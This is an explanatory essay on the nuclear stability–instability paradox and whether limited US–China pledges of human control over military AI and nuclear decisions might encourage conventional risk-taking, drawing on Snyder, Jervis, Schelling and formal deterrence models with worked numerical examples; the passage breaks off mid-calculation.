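# The stability–instability paradox and whether limited agreements on military AI encourage risk-taking below the nuclear level

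## Nuclear deterrence, levels of conflict and the question about AI agreements

The stability–instability paradox is the claim that when nuclear war between two nuclear-armed rivals becomes less likely, smaller conflicts between them become more likely, because each side feels safer provoking the other. Strategists developed the idea during the Cold War with arsenals in mind. Two countries that can destroy each other may both conclude that neither would dare to, and so feel freer to fight over a border or harass each other's ships. An agreement might have a similar effect. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and such a promise could change how risky other military uses of artificial intelligence appear.

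Emboldenment means taking a risk because some other danger seems to have shrunk. Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals promise each other that no machine will decide on nuclear use. Some months later, a naval commander on one side reviews a plan to send AI-controlled drones close to the other side's ships. Before the promise, the commander might have rejected the plan for fear that a collision could lead to nuclear war. Now nuclear war seems less likely, and the commander approves the plan.

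The effect of the agreement depends on whether commanders and political leaders actually reason this way, and whether they are right to. If they do and are right, the agreement lowers the risk of nuclear war but makes clashes more frequent, which is the usual form of the paradox. If they do and are wrong, because the drones can still set off a conflict that ends in nuclear use, the agreement leads to more clashes and does little to reduce the danger. If hardly any leaders reason this way, the agreement does not cause this particular harm.

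### Deterrence and second-strike capability

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act because acting would leave it worse off. A government can do this by making an attack look likely to fail or by threatening to punish the attacker afterwards. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of punishment, whose credibility depends on the weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate.

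In the 1950s many Western writers took that survival for granted. The journalist Richard Rovere supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and as many missiles. Wohlstetter (1958) disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, calculating that even at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. Deterrence depends on the capacity to "strike second", which Wohlstetter said requires a retaliatory force to overcome six obstacles. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker can look for the weakest point in that sequence.

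This capacity is usually called second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When both rivals have it, strategists describe them as mutually vulnerable. Kurita explains in *Revisiting Strategic Stability* that this vulnerability is that of the two societies, which neither government can protect, while the weapons are safe enough to be used in retaliation. Neither side then gains by striking first, so neither has to rush to attack for fear that the other will.

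Kurita recounts that in the 1950s the United States worried that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground. Protecting them would take years and a great deal of money, so in the meantime it planned to strike at the first sign that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. The Soviet Union, just as worried about its own forces, developed a similar doctrine in the 1960s, so each government was ready to start a nuclear war mainly because it thought the other might.

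### The nuclear threshold and how a conflict crosses it

The nuclear threshold is the point at which a conflict passes from conventional to nuclear weapons. No treaty sets this threshold. Each nuclear state decides for itself what would make it cross, and its rivals have to guess at some of this. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), China has said that it would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack, whereas Russia and the United States keep open the option of using them first against a broad range of threats, including non-nuclear ones. Alliances complicate the threshold further because a nuclear state may have promised to treat an attack on a partner as grounds for nuclear use.

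In its revised 2024 nuclear doctrine, Russia gave more weight to "aerospace attacks" as a condition for nuclear use and explicitly included uncrewed aircraft. SIPRI links the change to Russian concern about drone incursions during the war in Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces have used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. A commander planning a conventional drone operation near Russian forces could not assume that Russia would limit its response to conventional weapons.

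SIPRI distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a government intends it, for instance when it uses a nuclear weapon to avoid losing a conventional war. It is inadvertent when a government acts intentionally but doesn't foresee that it will cross a line that matters to its rival. In a well-known case from the Korean War, American officials considered in late 1950 whether an advance into North Korea might bring China into the war, and dismissed the possibility. Beijing had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and its intervention led to two more years of fighting. Accidental escalation begins with an event that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities.

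For the question about AI agreements, the last two kinds can both be called "inadvertent escalation", since no leader chose the result in either. The difference between them matters much less than their difference from deliberate escalation. Threats can deter a government from a step it is considering, but they do little to prevent a step it does not know it is taking. A promise about who makes nuclear decisions has a similar limit. It may reassure the commander that no program on the other side will launch missiles, but not that the people there will interpret the drones correctly.

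The commander should perhaps worry about this less than much writing on the subject implies. According to *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, few wars in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, and leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and the United States did not retaliate. The commander could fairly cite that record, but it covers only wars that nobody authorised. A president who mistakes a surveillance flight for an attack and orders retaliation has still authorised the war. The leaders of 1962 also held back partly because they feared what would come next, so their restraint is weaker evidence about leaders who have become less afraid.

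### What "stable" means at each level

The nuclear level is stable when neither side sees an advantage in using nuclear weapons first. Lower-level conflict is any use of force or provocation short of nuclear use, from border raids and proxy attacks to limited conventional war. That level is stable when neither side expects to gain by starting or widening such a conflict. Two countries can therefore be stable at the nuclear level while their soldiers shoot at each other. The stability–instability paradox is the claim that stability at the nuclear level helps cause instability below it. The American political scientists Glenn Snyder and Robert Jervis gave the argument its standard forms, but Kurita finds that scholars still share no clear definition of how the effect works or what it leads to.

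"Strategic stability" is harder to pin down. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a use of the term in a joint statement of 1990, according to McDowell (2025), in *Stability by Any Other Name*, and they tied it closely to removing the incentive for a nuclear first strike. Usage has spread a long way since. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three senses that the American arms negotiator Edward Warner had distinguished:

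- the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability);
- the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states;
- a regional or global environment in which states live in peace and harmony.

Acton prefers a narrower definition than any of these, under which a deterrence relationship is stable if neither party has or sees a reason to change its nuclear posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Changes in posture range from firing a weapon to building new ones over several years. Acton also argues that a frightened government might more plausibly use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than attempt a massive disarming strike, the only form of instability that people tended to picture during the Cold War.

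The stability–instability paradox is coherent only if strategic stability is defined narrowly, to mean that neither of two nuclear rivals has reason to strike first with nuclear weapons and that a conventional clash between them is unlikely to turn nuclear. One can then ask whether this stability encourages conventional clashes. If strategic stability meant that nuclear states do not fight each other, the claim that it causes them to fight would contradict itself.

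Governments often use "strategic stability" in a much wider sense. McDowell shows that Russia's 2010 military doctrine placed attempts to destabilise individual states next to threats to strategic stability, probably in response to the popular uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), the two governments named the expansion of alliances near their borders, missiles stationed abroad, American missile defence and weapons in space as dangers to strategic stability. Acton notes that some Chinese scholars have doubted that the classic concept fits relations between China and the United States at all, because the two were so unequal in power. American and Chinese officials who both praise an AI agreement as good for "strategic stability" may therefore have different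 benefits in mind.

Not everyone accepts that more strategic stability is always better. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, goes back to Thomas Schelling, the economist whom strategists usually credit with the concept, and finds that two of his aims conflicted. Around 1960 Schelling was promoting arms control that would leave both superpowers safe from a first strike. But in July 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening West Berlin, he wrote a memo for President Kennedy arguing that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim to raise the risk for Moscow, and that destroying targets was incidental. The United States could not defend the city with conventional forces, so it depended on Soviet fear that a local war would escalate out of control. A perfectly stable nuclear balance would have reduced that fear. In 2013 Schelling was still asking whether strategic stability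 is "always, usually, or seldom, a good thing".

### Where military AI sits and what an agreement can reach

Military AI is too varied for one promise to cover easily. SIPRI groups the uses that could raise nuclear risk by type of system: nuclear command, control and communications, which includes early warning; vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons; and all non-nuclear systems. When judging an agreement, it helps to divide the uses slightly differently, separating the launch decision from the information behind it, because a government can keep a promise about the decision while leaving machines to handle most of the information.

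| Layer | Examples of AI use | Reach of the 2024 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions | Choosing or ordering a nuclear strike | Affirms human control |
| Warning and intelligence that inform them | Detecting missile launches, tracking submarines, assessing an enemy's intentions | General call for prudence |
| Conventional operations | Selecting targets, recommending courses of action, flying autonomous drones | General call for prudence |

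Some systems fall into more than one category. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, so even if a human orders its release, a machine could control much of what follows.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Lieutenant General Shanahan (2025) worries more about the middle layer than about the launch decision. Automating launch authority is a grave risk, but it is well understood and relatively easy to rule out. A leader's picture of a crisis, however, comes from a very large number of systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could do so. An error in one AI model can pass through several others before it reaches the president, who may not know that AI had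 any part in the assessment. People under time pressure also tend to trust machine output. A promise that a human will make the decision does not prevent that human from relying on such an error.

Conventional operations can also affect the nuclear level, because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. SIPRI gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. If an adversary used AI to mount a cyberattack on such a satellite as part of a conventional campaign, the United States might conclude that the attack was meant to disable its early warning before a nuclear strike. AI could also help conventional forces find mobile missiles and submarines, which would weaken second-strike capability. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term and thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan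 and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Not every drone flight is a nuclear risk, and how close the commander's operation comes to the nuclear threshold depends on what the drones are doing and which ships they approach.

A bounded agreement restrains one narrow act and leaves the rest of a field unrestrained. The 2024 statement is an example. By the White House account, the two presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The second point covers warning systems and drones but rules out no particular use of either. Even for launch decisions, the practical change may have been small. Shanahan, writing ten months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. The danger the statement addressed was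 already slight, so it gave commanders little reason to feel much safer.

A later understanding extends further into conventional operations. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". The commander's plan would probably comply on either count, since a few drones near a group of ships hardly amount to a major operation, and a human approved the plan.

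## The argument of Snyder and Jervis, premise by premise

A commander who approves a drone flight because nuclear war now seems less likely is following an argument about as old as the hydrogen bomb. Strategists first applied it to the Soviet Union, fearing that once its leaders felt safe from an American nuclear attack, they would try smaller acts of aggression they had previously thought too dangerous.

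### From Liddell Hart to Jervis

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank in Washington, writes in *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that the debate in the first years after Hiroshima was about putting nuclear weapons under international control or, failing that, preventing their further use in battle. Few people then asked whether the bomb might make small wars easier, but the hydrogen bomb changed the discussion. In 1954 the British military historian B.H. Liddell Hart wrote that to the extent that the new weapon made full-scale war less likely, it "increases the possibility of limited war pursued by widespread local aggression". He seems to have repeated the point, since *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) dates it to 1956 and *Le paradoxe de la stabilité/instabilité* (Schu, 2013) cites it from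 a 1960 book.

Also in 1954, the Eisenhower administration announced the policy of massive retaliation. The United States would answer Soviet aggression, including a conventional invasion of Western Europe, with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union itself. Kurita explains that NATO relied on this threat because Western strategists assumed the Soviet bloc had stronger conventional forces. As the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, carrying out the threat would have been suicidal.

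Glenn Snyder took up this weakness in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). He wrote that if the Soviets faced only the threat of massive retaliation, they probably saw "a range of minor ventures which they can undertake with impunity", even though there was some chance of retaliation.

Four years later, in a chapter called "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", Snyder generalized the point about one policy. The more stable the nuclear balance (the "balance of terror") was, the less stable the overall balance would be at lower levels of violence. He began with the case in which neither side has a "full first-strike capability", the ability to destroy the other's nuclear forces in one attack. If both know this, "they will be less inhibited about initiating conventional war", and about using a few nuclear weapons in a limited way. Snyder presented this as a point that other strategists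 often made, and he did not call it a paradox.

He then added that "one could argue precisely the opposite". Krepon, who had praised the chapter, admits in the Arms Control Wonk essay that he found this remark only when he later went back to the original.

The most plausible version of the opposite argument is that a stable nuclear balance can make lower levels of conflict more stable too. If each side's nuclear forces are vulnerable to attack, a border war could lead straight to an all-out nuclear attack, because each government fears being hit first. If both sides protect their forces, that becomes unlikely, but gradual escalation becomes easier. Either side can send more troops, then bomb air bases, then use one or two small nuclear weapons, without expecting an immediate all-out reply. Snyder's sentence about limited nuclear use describes the later steps of that escalation. A government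 that looks ahead and sees no obvious place for the escalation to stop may decide not to start the border war. Logic alone cannot settle which argument is right, because that depends on whether leaders fear a sudden all-out attack or gradual escalation more.

The statement of the paradox that most people now cite comes from Robert Jervis's *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). He argued that as the military balance grows more stable against all-out nuclear war, "it will become less stable at lower levels of violence". Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes a longer version in which Jervis described each side as "relatively free to engage in provocations and military actions" below the nuclear level. The idea had its name by 1984, when Jervis used it in a heading of his concluding chapter, but Krepon could not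 find out who had coined it.

The claim became broader after Snyder. He wrote about conventional war and limited nuclear use, and treated interference in the politics of poorer countries separately, as part of the "balance of persuasion". Jervis's word "provocations" covers far more, and Krepon reads the formula as including proxy wars and general mischief-making. Some of the Cold War episodes that people now cite as evidence for "Snyder's paradox" therefore fall outside what Snyder described.

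Jervis returned to the subject in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Much of that book gives reasons to doubt the paradox, since it argues more broadly that two countries with secure second-strike forces cannot win a war against each other and so have strong reasons to avoid crises.

### The argument in five steps

Neither Snyder nor Jervis set out the argument as a numbered list, but it needs roughly these steps:

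1. All-out nuclear war would cost either government more than it could gain, so neither would choose it.
2. Each government knows that this is true of the other.
3. Neither will therefore answer a limited provocation with nuclear weapons.
4. At least one government wants something that a limited provocation could win.
5. Provocation is therefore more attractive than it would be if nuclear war were more likely.

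Step 1 probably holds when the stakes are small. No government would accept the loss of its cities to recover a ridge or avenge a damaged ship. The step is less certain when a provocation grows into a war that threatens a country's survival. Kurita points out that a state facing total defeat might rationally use nuclear weapons even if it expected nuclear retaliation. The superpowers' plans are harder to interpret. Neither country fully accepted that it had to remain vulnerable. The United States kept looking for ways to destroy Soviet weapons before launch, and Soviet strategy still rested on the ability to win a nuclear war. Yet by the 1970s Soviet military leaders recognised that a meaningful victory was impossible, so preparing for nuclear war did not mean they were willing to choose one.

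The two sides often lacked the knowledge described in step 2. Kurita notes that Moscow saw the American search for more usable nuclear options as preparation for a first strike. According to Krepon, both governments believed the danger was growing as their arsenals grew, which made the "stability" half of the paradox doubtful even in the case strategists had devised it for.

The timing of the worst crises also fits the argument poorly. Krepon places the gravest ones, over Korea, Berlin and Cuba, in the first fifteen years of the nuclear competition, when fear and ignorance were greatest. If confidence in nuclear stability caused provocation, the worst provocations should have come later, once both sides had forces that could survive an attack. The early crises are therefore poor evidence for the paradox, since they look more like a result of new weapons and unfamiliar rules than of two governments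 feeling safe. By the time both sides had survivable forces, the superpowers may have learned which provocations to avoid, and this could have hidden the effect of greater confidence.

### Whether a small war stays small

Step 3 does not quite follow from the two before it, which show that neither government would choose nuclear war in reply to a provocation. A provocation could still lead to a nuclear war that no one wanted when the fighting began.

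Schelling (1980) built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A government that cannot credibly promise to destroy itself over a province can still credibly send troops to defend the province, knowing that the fighting might get out of hand. A local commander might exceed orders, or a radar operator might mistake one kind of missile for another. The other side cannot dismiss this danger on the grounds that nuclear war would be irrational, because such a war could start without a rational decision.

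Even a very small chance of nuclear war can be enough to deter a limited attack. Suppose a leader thinks a battle over a ridge has a one in a thousand chance of ending in a nuclear war that would kill 20 million people in the leader's country. The expected toll from nuclear war is then 20,000 deaths, in addition to any in the battle itself, and few ridges are worth that many lives.

Snyder's earlier work on deterrence fits this picture better than his 1965 sentence does. Yamashita summarises a 1959 study in which Snyder compared two kinds of threat. A threat to block an attack with conventional forces is likely to be carried out, and the attacker can estimate the losses fairly well. A threat of nuclear punishment is much less believable, but the damage would be enormous and hard to calculate. An attacker therefore can't necessarily ignore the nuclear threat just because it is unlikely to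 be carried out.

During the Cold War, one group of Western writers concluded that even the slightest risk of escalation would deter an invasion of Western Europe. The political scientist Charles Glaser called them the "punitive retaliation" school, and Kurita adopts his classification. Others thought that NATO had to make its nuclear threats more believable, a policy known as coupling. The idea of escalation by chance is still current. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* formally models deterrence when conventional fighting could lead to a nuclear exchange by accident.

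Jervis's own view was close to Schelling's. He stated the most quoted version of the paradox in his 1984 book, but rejected its strong form about 120 pages later. As Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) point out in *No paradox here?*, he argued there that nuclear stability does not make conventional conflict worse, because a challenger could not be sure that "the situation would remain under control".

The Soviet bloc never invaded the West, but this does not decide the matter, because three different explanations would each lead one to expect it. The remaining chance of nuclear war may have been enough to deter an invasion. Kapur, in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, replies that NATO had deliberately raised the risk of escalation, so the peace may show that this remedy for the paradox worked. Or Moscow may never have wanted to invade, and Kurita notes that scholars still dispute whether it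 did.

Defenders of the paradox have a better reply to Schelling, that their argument doesn't require the danger to vanish. Under step 5, provocation becomes more attractive if leaders think the risk has fallen, however much risk remains. Snyder allowed for some real probability of retaliation in 1961, and his 1965 phrase, "less inhibited", is comparative. Kapur adds that the paradox depends on the probability of escalation as decision-makers perceive it, and that their perceptions can change over time.

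Secure forces may even reduce the kind of danger Schelling had in mind. A government whose weapons would survive an attack has less reason to launch them in panic, and Kurita regards that panic as a major reason a limited conflict might end in all-out nuclear war. Gavin found that Schelling's own aims conflict in this way, because a safer balance leaves less fear for anyone to exploit.

This reply supports the direction of the effect but does little to establish its size. Suppose the leader in the earlier example halves the estimated chance of nuclear war, to one in two thousand, because forces are better protected. The expected number of deaths from taking the ridge falls from 20,000 to 10,000, but the leader still leaves the ridge alone. Only a leader who was already close to acting would now decide to act.

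The effect could be much larger if leaders treat small chances as zero. A leader might worry about a one-in-a-thousand chance but ignore one in two thousand, and so go from being deterred to feeling free to act. Snyder seems to have imagined Soviet leaders in roughly this way when he wrote of ventures "with impunity". Whether real leaders think like this depends on the individual, and Bailo and Goldsmith warn that the motives behind military decisions are notoriously hard to confirm. A claim made after a border clash that the attackers thought the risk had fallen is worth little without some record of what they believed beforehand.

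### Who has something to gain

The paradox describes the removal of a restraint but doesn't give a state a reason to attack, so the argument also needs step 4. For example, France and Britain both have nuclear weapons, but neither is tempted to seize the other's territory, however stable the balance between them.

Even a government with a motive to attack may gain nothing from greater stability. Snyder thought a stable nuclear balance would return conventional rivalry to "something approaching its pre-nuclear dimensions". Kurita infers that stability can encourage only attacks that nuclear threats had been preventing. If a country was holding back because its army was too weak or because the prize was not worth a war, those reasons remain when nuclear war becomes less likely.

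Step 5 also has a gap. When nuclear war becomes less likely, the victim of a provocation has less to fear too, and can hit back harder with conventional forces. This hardly mattered in the Europe that Snyder had in mind, because Western strategists expected the Soviet side to win a conventional war. But a weaker country that provoked a stronger one might find that nuclear stability had removed its best protection against a conventional counterattack. The conclusion therefore holds mainly for a government that expects to do well in a fight without nuclear weapons.

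This restriction weakens the argument less when the provocation is too small to justify a serious reply. A country can fly a drone near a warship without being confident of winning a war at sea. But the paradox may not be needed to explain such acts. Kurita observes that a government can sometimes commit violence too minor to provoke retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons.

### Four claims under one name

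Writers use "stability–instability paradox" for several different claims. Kroenig and Trager, drawing on the political scientist Philipp Bleek, distinguish the standard claim, which concerns the stability of the nuclear balance, from three others: that acquiring nuclear weapons for the first time leads to more conventional conflict, that enlarging an existing arsenal does so, and that nuclear instability itself leads to conventional war. A hypothetical dispute between two neighbouring countries, Orsa and Velm, illustrates the differences. Both claim a mountain ridge. Velm holds it, and Orsa's generals have a plan to seize it overnight with 500 soldiers.

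In the standard version, both countries have nuclear bombers parked in the open, and each could destroy the other's in a surprise attack. Orsa has the stronger army but leaves the ridge alone, because a battle there might panic either government into launching first. Then both countries move their nuclear weapons onto submarines, without adding any warheads. A battle now seems much less likely to set off a nuclear attack, so Orsa takes the ridge.

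To illustrate the claim about acquisition, suppose instead that Orsa begins with no nuclear weapons. It has left the ridge alone because Velm might respond by marching on Orsa's capital. Orsa tests a bomb, builds a few more, and seizes the ridge because it believes Velm will no longer dare to march. The nuclear balance between them need not be stable for this to happen. Velm may be able to destroy Orsa's first few weapons easily, which would make the balance very unstable.

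In a third case, both countries have had secure nuclear forces for decades, and Orsa expands its arsenal from 100 warheads to 300. Its ministers think the larger number will make Velm back down, so they order the attack. This case illustrates the claim that larger arsenals embolden states. If Velm can still retaliate, the extra warheads have not made the nuclear balance more stable. If Orsa can now destroy Velm's forces in a first strike, the balance has become less stable, and the standard claim implies more caution from both sides.

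If Orsa instead has the weaker army, it takes the ridge because it expects Velm to hold back for fear that a large counterattack would drive Orsa to use nuclear weapons. Orsa provokes Velm because of the nuclear danger, which is how Kapur explains the violence between India and Pakistan. Without that danger, Velm could retake the ridge with its stronger army, and Orsa would do better not to take it.

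Schu considers the difference between Kapur's account and the usual one mostly a matter of wording. In his view, a limited war can seem safe for two reasons. Nuclear threats may be so hard to believe that an attacker ignores them, as Western strategists feared in 1950s Europe. Or nuclear deterrence may work so well that both sides take care to keep any fight small. Schu thinks most writers mean the second, which is indeed close to Kapur's account, since fear of nuclear war keeps the fight small. But the difference is more than wording, because the two accounts have opposite implications for what would happen if nuclear war became less likely. A strong Orsa would be more tempted by the ridge, and a weak Orsa would be less tempted.

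Careful writers also move between these claims. Bailo and Goldsmith treat as standard the hypothesis that pairs of nuclear-armed states will fight more than they would without nuclear weapons. This claim is about having the weapons and could be true even if the stability of the balance made no difference. Park also focuses on the weapons themselves in *Nuclear Opportunism*, concluding from conflicts in 2025 that they have become "enablers" of limited conventional force. As E-International Relations recounts, writers have drawn opposite lessons about the war in Ukraine from the paradox. The political scientist Andrew Kydd took it as a reason to hope that the war would not escalate, while Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson used it to argue that a wider conventional war had become more likely.

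Evidence that new or larger arsenals embolden governments does little to show that an agreement about nuclear decisions would do the same, because the agreement gives neither side a first bomb or a larger arsenal. The standard claim fits such an agreement best, provided that the agreement makes nuclear war seem less likely. Between rivals like Velm and a weak Orsa, the same agreement could make the weaker side more cautious.

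## Formal models and a worked example

Arguments about whether nuclear stability encourages a strong Orsa to take risks or restrains a weak one depend on assumptions about what each government fears. Writers often leave these assumptions unstated, but formal models make them explicit. The three models below differ mainly in how a conventional war becomes nuclear. In Powell (2015), *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, the risk of nuclear escalation grows with the amount of force the challenger uses. In Kroenig and Trager's model, a government chooses to launch a nuclear first strike. In Schram's, the war turns nuclear by accident. A pledge of human control over nuclear decisions, such as the 2024 statement, could matter a good deal in Schram's model but hardly at all in Kroenig and Trager's.

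### Force and nuclear risk

Older models of brinkmanship, in which two rivals keep raising the risk of disaster until one backs down, gave military strength almost no role. In Powell's model, a challenger that commits more force is more likely to win a conventional fight, but the fight is also more likely to end in nuclear war. *Threading the Needle* (2025), which examines conventional threats in nuclear crises, treats this trade-off as a practical planning problem. A state can manage it if it has a limited military option that would succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect.

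In Powell's game, the challenger first chooses how much force to use, which sets a minimum level of nuclear risk. The defender can accept that minimum or raise the risk further, for example by putting its nuclear forces on higher alert. The challenger then stands firm or quits, without knowing how resolute the defender is. Powell's online appendix shows that when the challenger uses little force, the defender adds no risk and the two sides fight. Above a certain amount of force, a resolute defender raises the risk to the most the challenger will tolerate, and the challenger sometimes backs down. The more likely the challenger is to face a resolute defender, the less force it uses.

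Powell calls the nuclear balance more stable when extra force adds less risk. In his model, a more stable balance should bring more large conventional wars but fewer small clashes. The popular version of the paradox differs slightly, since it holds that stability encourages provocations of every size.

An example with invented numbers, which leaves out the defender's reply, shows why. A challenger wants a prize worth 1 and would lose 20 in a nuclear war. A raid has a 0.4% chance of causing nuclear war and, if it doesn't, a 30% chance of winning the prize. A full offensive has a 4% chance of causing nuclear war and, if it doesn't, an 80% chance of winning the prize. The raid is worth about 0.22 to the challenger and the offensive about −0.03, so the challenger chooses the raid. If an agreement halves both nuclear risks, the raid is worth about 0.26 and the offensive about 0.38, so the challenger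 launches the offensive. The agreement makes each operation safer but raises the nuclear risk the challenger takes from 0.4% to 2%.

If leaders reason like this, counting incidents would be a poor way to detect whether an agreement has emboldened them. The naval commander from the earlier example might send no more missions than before, but use more drones on each and fly them closer to the other side's ships.

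### The incentive to strike first

Kroenig and Trager, who also tested the paradox statistically, model two states disputing a prize and leave out accidents. Either state can start a conventional war. If one does, both decide at the same moment whether to launch nuclear weapons. Their decisions depend on how well each would do by striking first, which depends on how many of the other side's weapons would survive.

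Suppose Velm holds the ridge, Orsa wants it, and it is worth 1 to each. Orsa has a 60% chance of winning a conventional war, and fighting would inflict a loss of 0.1 on each side. Orsa now has nothing, and the war is worth 0.5 to it and 0.3 to Velm. Orsa could not carry out a successful nuclear first strike, but Velm could with probability b. Velm's expected loss from striking first is 10 × (1 − b), so the strike is worth b − 10(1 − b) to Velm.

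If b is 0.5, a first strike is worth −4.5 to Velm. Velm would rather fight conventionally, so Orsa attacks the ridge. If b is 0.95, a first strike is worth 0.45, more than the 0.3 that Velm could expect from a conventional war. Velm would launch once fighting began, so Orsa would want to launch before its own weapons were destroyed. Both governments can foresee this, so Orsa leaves the ridge alone. Velm's first-strike advantage is enough to prevent conventional war even though Orsa has none.

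The game has another solution, in which both sides expect any challenge to lead to a nuclear attack, so neither side ever challenges the other. Kroenig and Trager set this solution aside because nuclear powers have fought many low-level conflicts.

A promise about who decides on nuclear use does not make weapons more or less vulnerable, so it leaves b almost unchanged and, in this model, would not embolden anyone. It might even make conventional war slightly less likely if it led a government to give up a system that guarantees retaliation after its leaders are dead. Such a system gives an enemy less reason to try to kill the leaders in a surprise attack, so giving it up would make striking first slightly more attractive to a rival.

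Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that their result can reverse in models where nuclear war happens by chance, so that the danger emboldens a weak Orsa. They expect these reversals to be exceptions, but in Schram's model they arise under ordinary conditions.

### Conventional war that turns nuclear by accident

Schram considers disputes that matter to both sides, but not enough for either to start a nuclear war deliberately. The defender first decides how heavily to arm, which determines p, its chance of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to try to take the disputed asset. If it tries, the defender either gives way or fights. A fight can end in victory for either side or in a nuclear exchange that neither intended.

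The rate at which the conflict ends, by any of these routes, is

h = n + α/(p(1 − p))

Here n is the rate at which the conflict turns nuclear. The other term is the rate at which it ends conventionally, and α sets how quickly conventional wars are usually decided. The conflict's expected length is 1/h, and the chance that it ends in nuclear war is n/h.

The conventional term is smallest when p is 0.5. Evenly matched armies fight longer, so there is more time for a radar to fail or a pilot to misread a map. With α at 1 and n at 0.1, a war between evenly matched armies has a 2.4% chance of turning nuclear. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the chance of nuclear war falls to 0.9%.

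Schram infers that fear of nuclear war sometimes leads a government to use more force so that it can finish quickly. Powell's model implies restraint, because in that model extra force always adds risk. Schram's main example is Hungary in 1956, where 30,000 Soviet troops invaded and defeated the uprising within eight days. By the same reasoning, a pledge that lowered n could make governments less anxious to end a war quickly, and a longer war leaves more time for accidents.

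This part of the theory is fairly fragile. *Verifying Schram's nuclear-deterrence model* (2026) rederived the main results and found no serious error. An agent, apparently an AI system, then built its own model from only Schram's abstract and introduction. In that model, nuclear risk also shortened wars, but it did so by leading both sides to arm more heavily, and it did not push them towards a lopsided balance. The replication also notes that Khrushchev's weak position at home and the simultaneous Suez crisis could explain the Soviet haste in Hungary.

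The agent did reproduce Schram's other main result, that nuclear risk can make deterrence either easier or harder. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Schram's introduction already explains both effects. The better reason to accept the result is that the defender also fears an accidental nuclear war.

### Automated launch and the accident rate

Schram lists several factors that raise n, including large arsenals, accident-prone forces, fighting near nuclear infrastructure, the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and decentralised or automated launch decisions. A credible pledge of human control would therefore lower n by removing the last of these factors or ruling it out for the future, but it would not change the others.

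The best-known precedent for automated launch was only partly automatic. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once officers had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Because a human still made the final decision, a promise of human control might not forbid such a system.

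Some governments may want the danger that automation creates. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader can make a suicidal threat more credible by handing the decision to a machine, because a machine can carry out the threat regardless of the consequences. In survey experiments, they asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, and varied the kind of threat that Russia made. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. Some evidence, though not consistent across the samples, also suggested that automation made threats more credible or more effective.

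Members of the public thought automated threats were more likely than other threats to lead to accidental nuclear use, but there was no significant difference among members of parliament. If the politicians who make decisions do not associate automation with accidents, a pledge against automation will do little to make them feel safer, and so little to embolden them. The result is only suggestive, because legislators surveyed about a hypothetical war may not think as a president would in a real one.

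A rival also has to believe the pledge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that states would keep to such a red line, citing Dead Hand and the appeal that automated nuclear decisions might have for weaker states losing ground. If the rival shares this doubt, the pledge may lower the real value of n without changing anyone's behaviour. That would be good for safety, because accidents would become less likely and nobody would take extra risks in response.

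### A pledge applied to three disputes

Suppose two evenly matched states, with p at 0.5 and α at 1, sign a pledge that halves n from 0.1 to 0.05. Nuclear war would cost each of them 20, and conventional fighting costs each 0.5 per unit of time. The defender's strength stays fixed. The challenger's payoff from war is then

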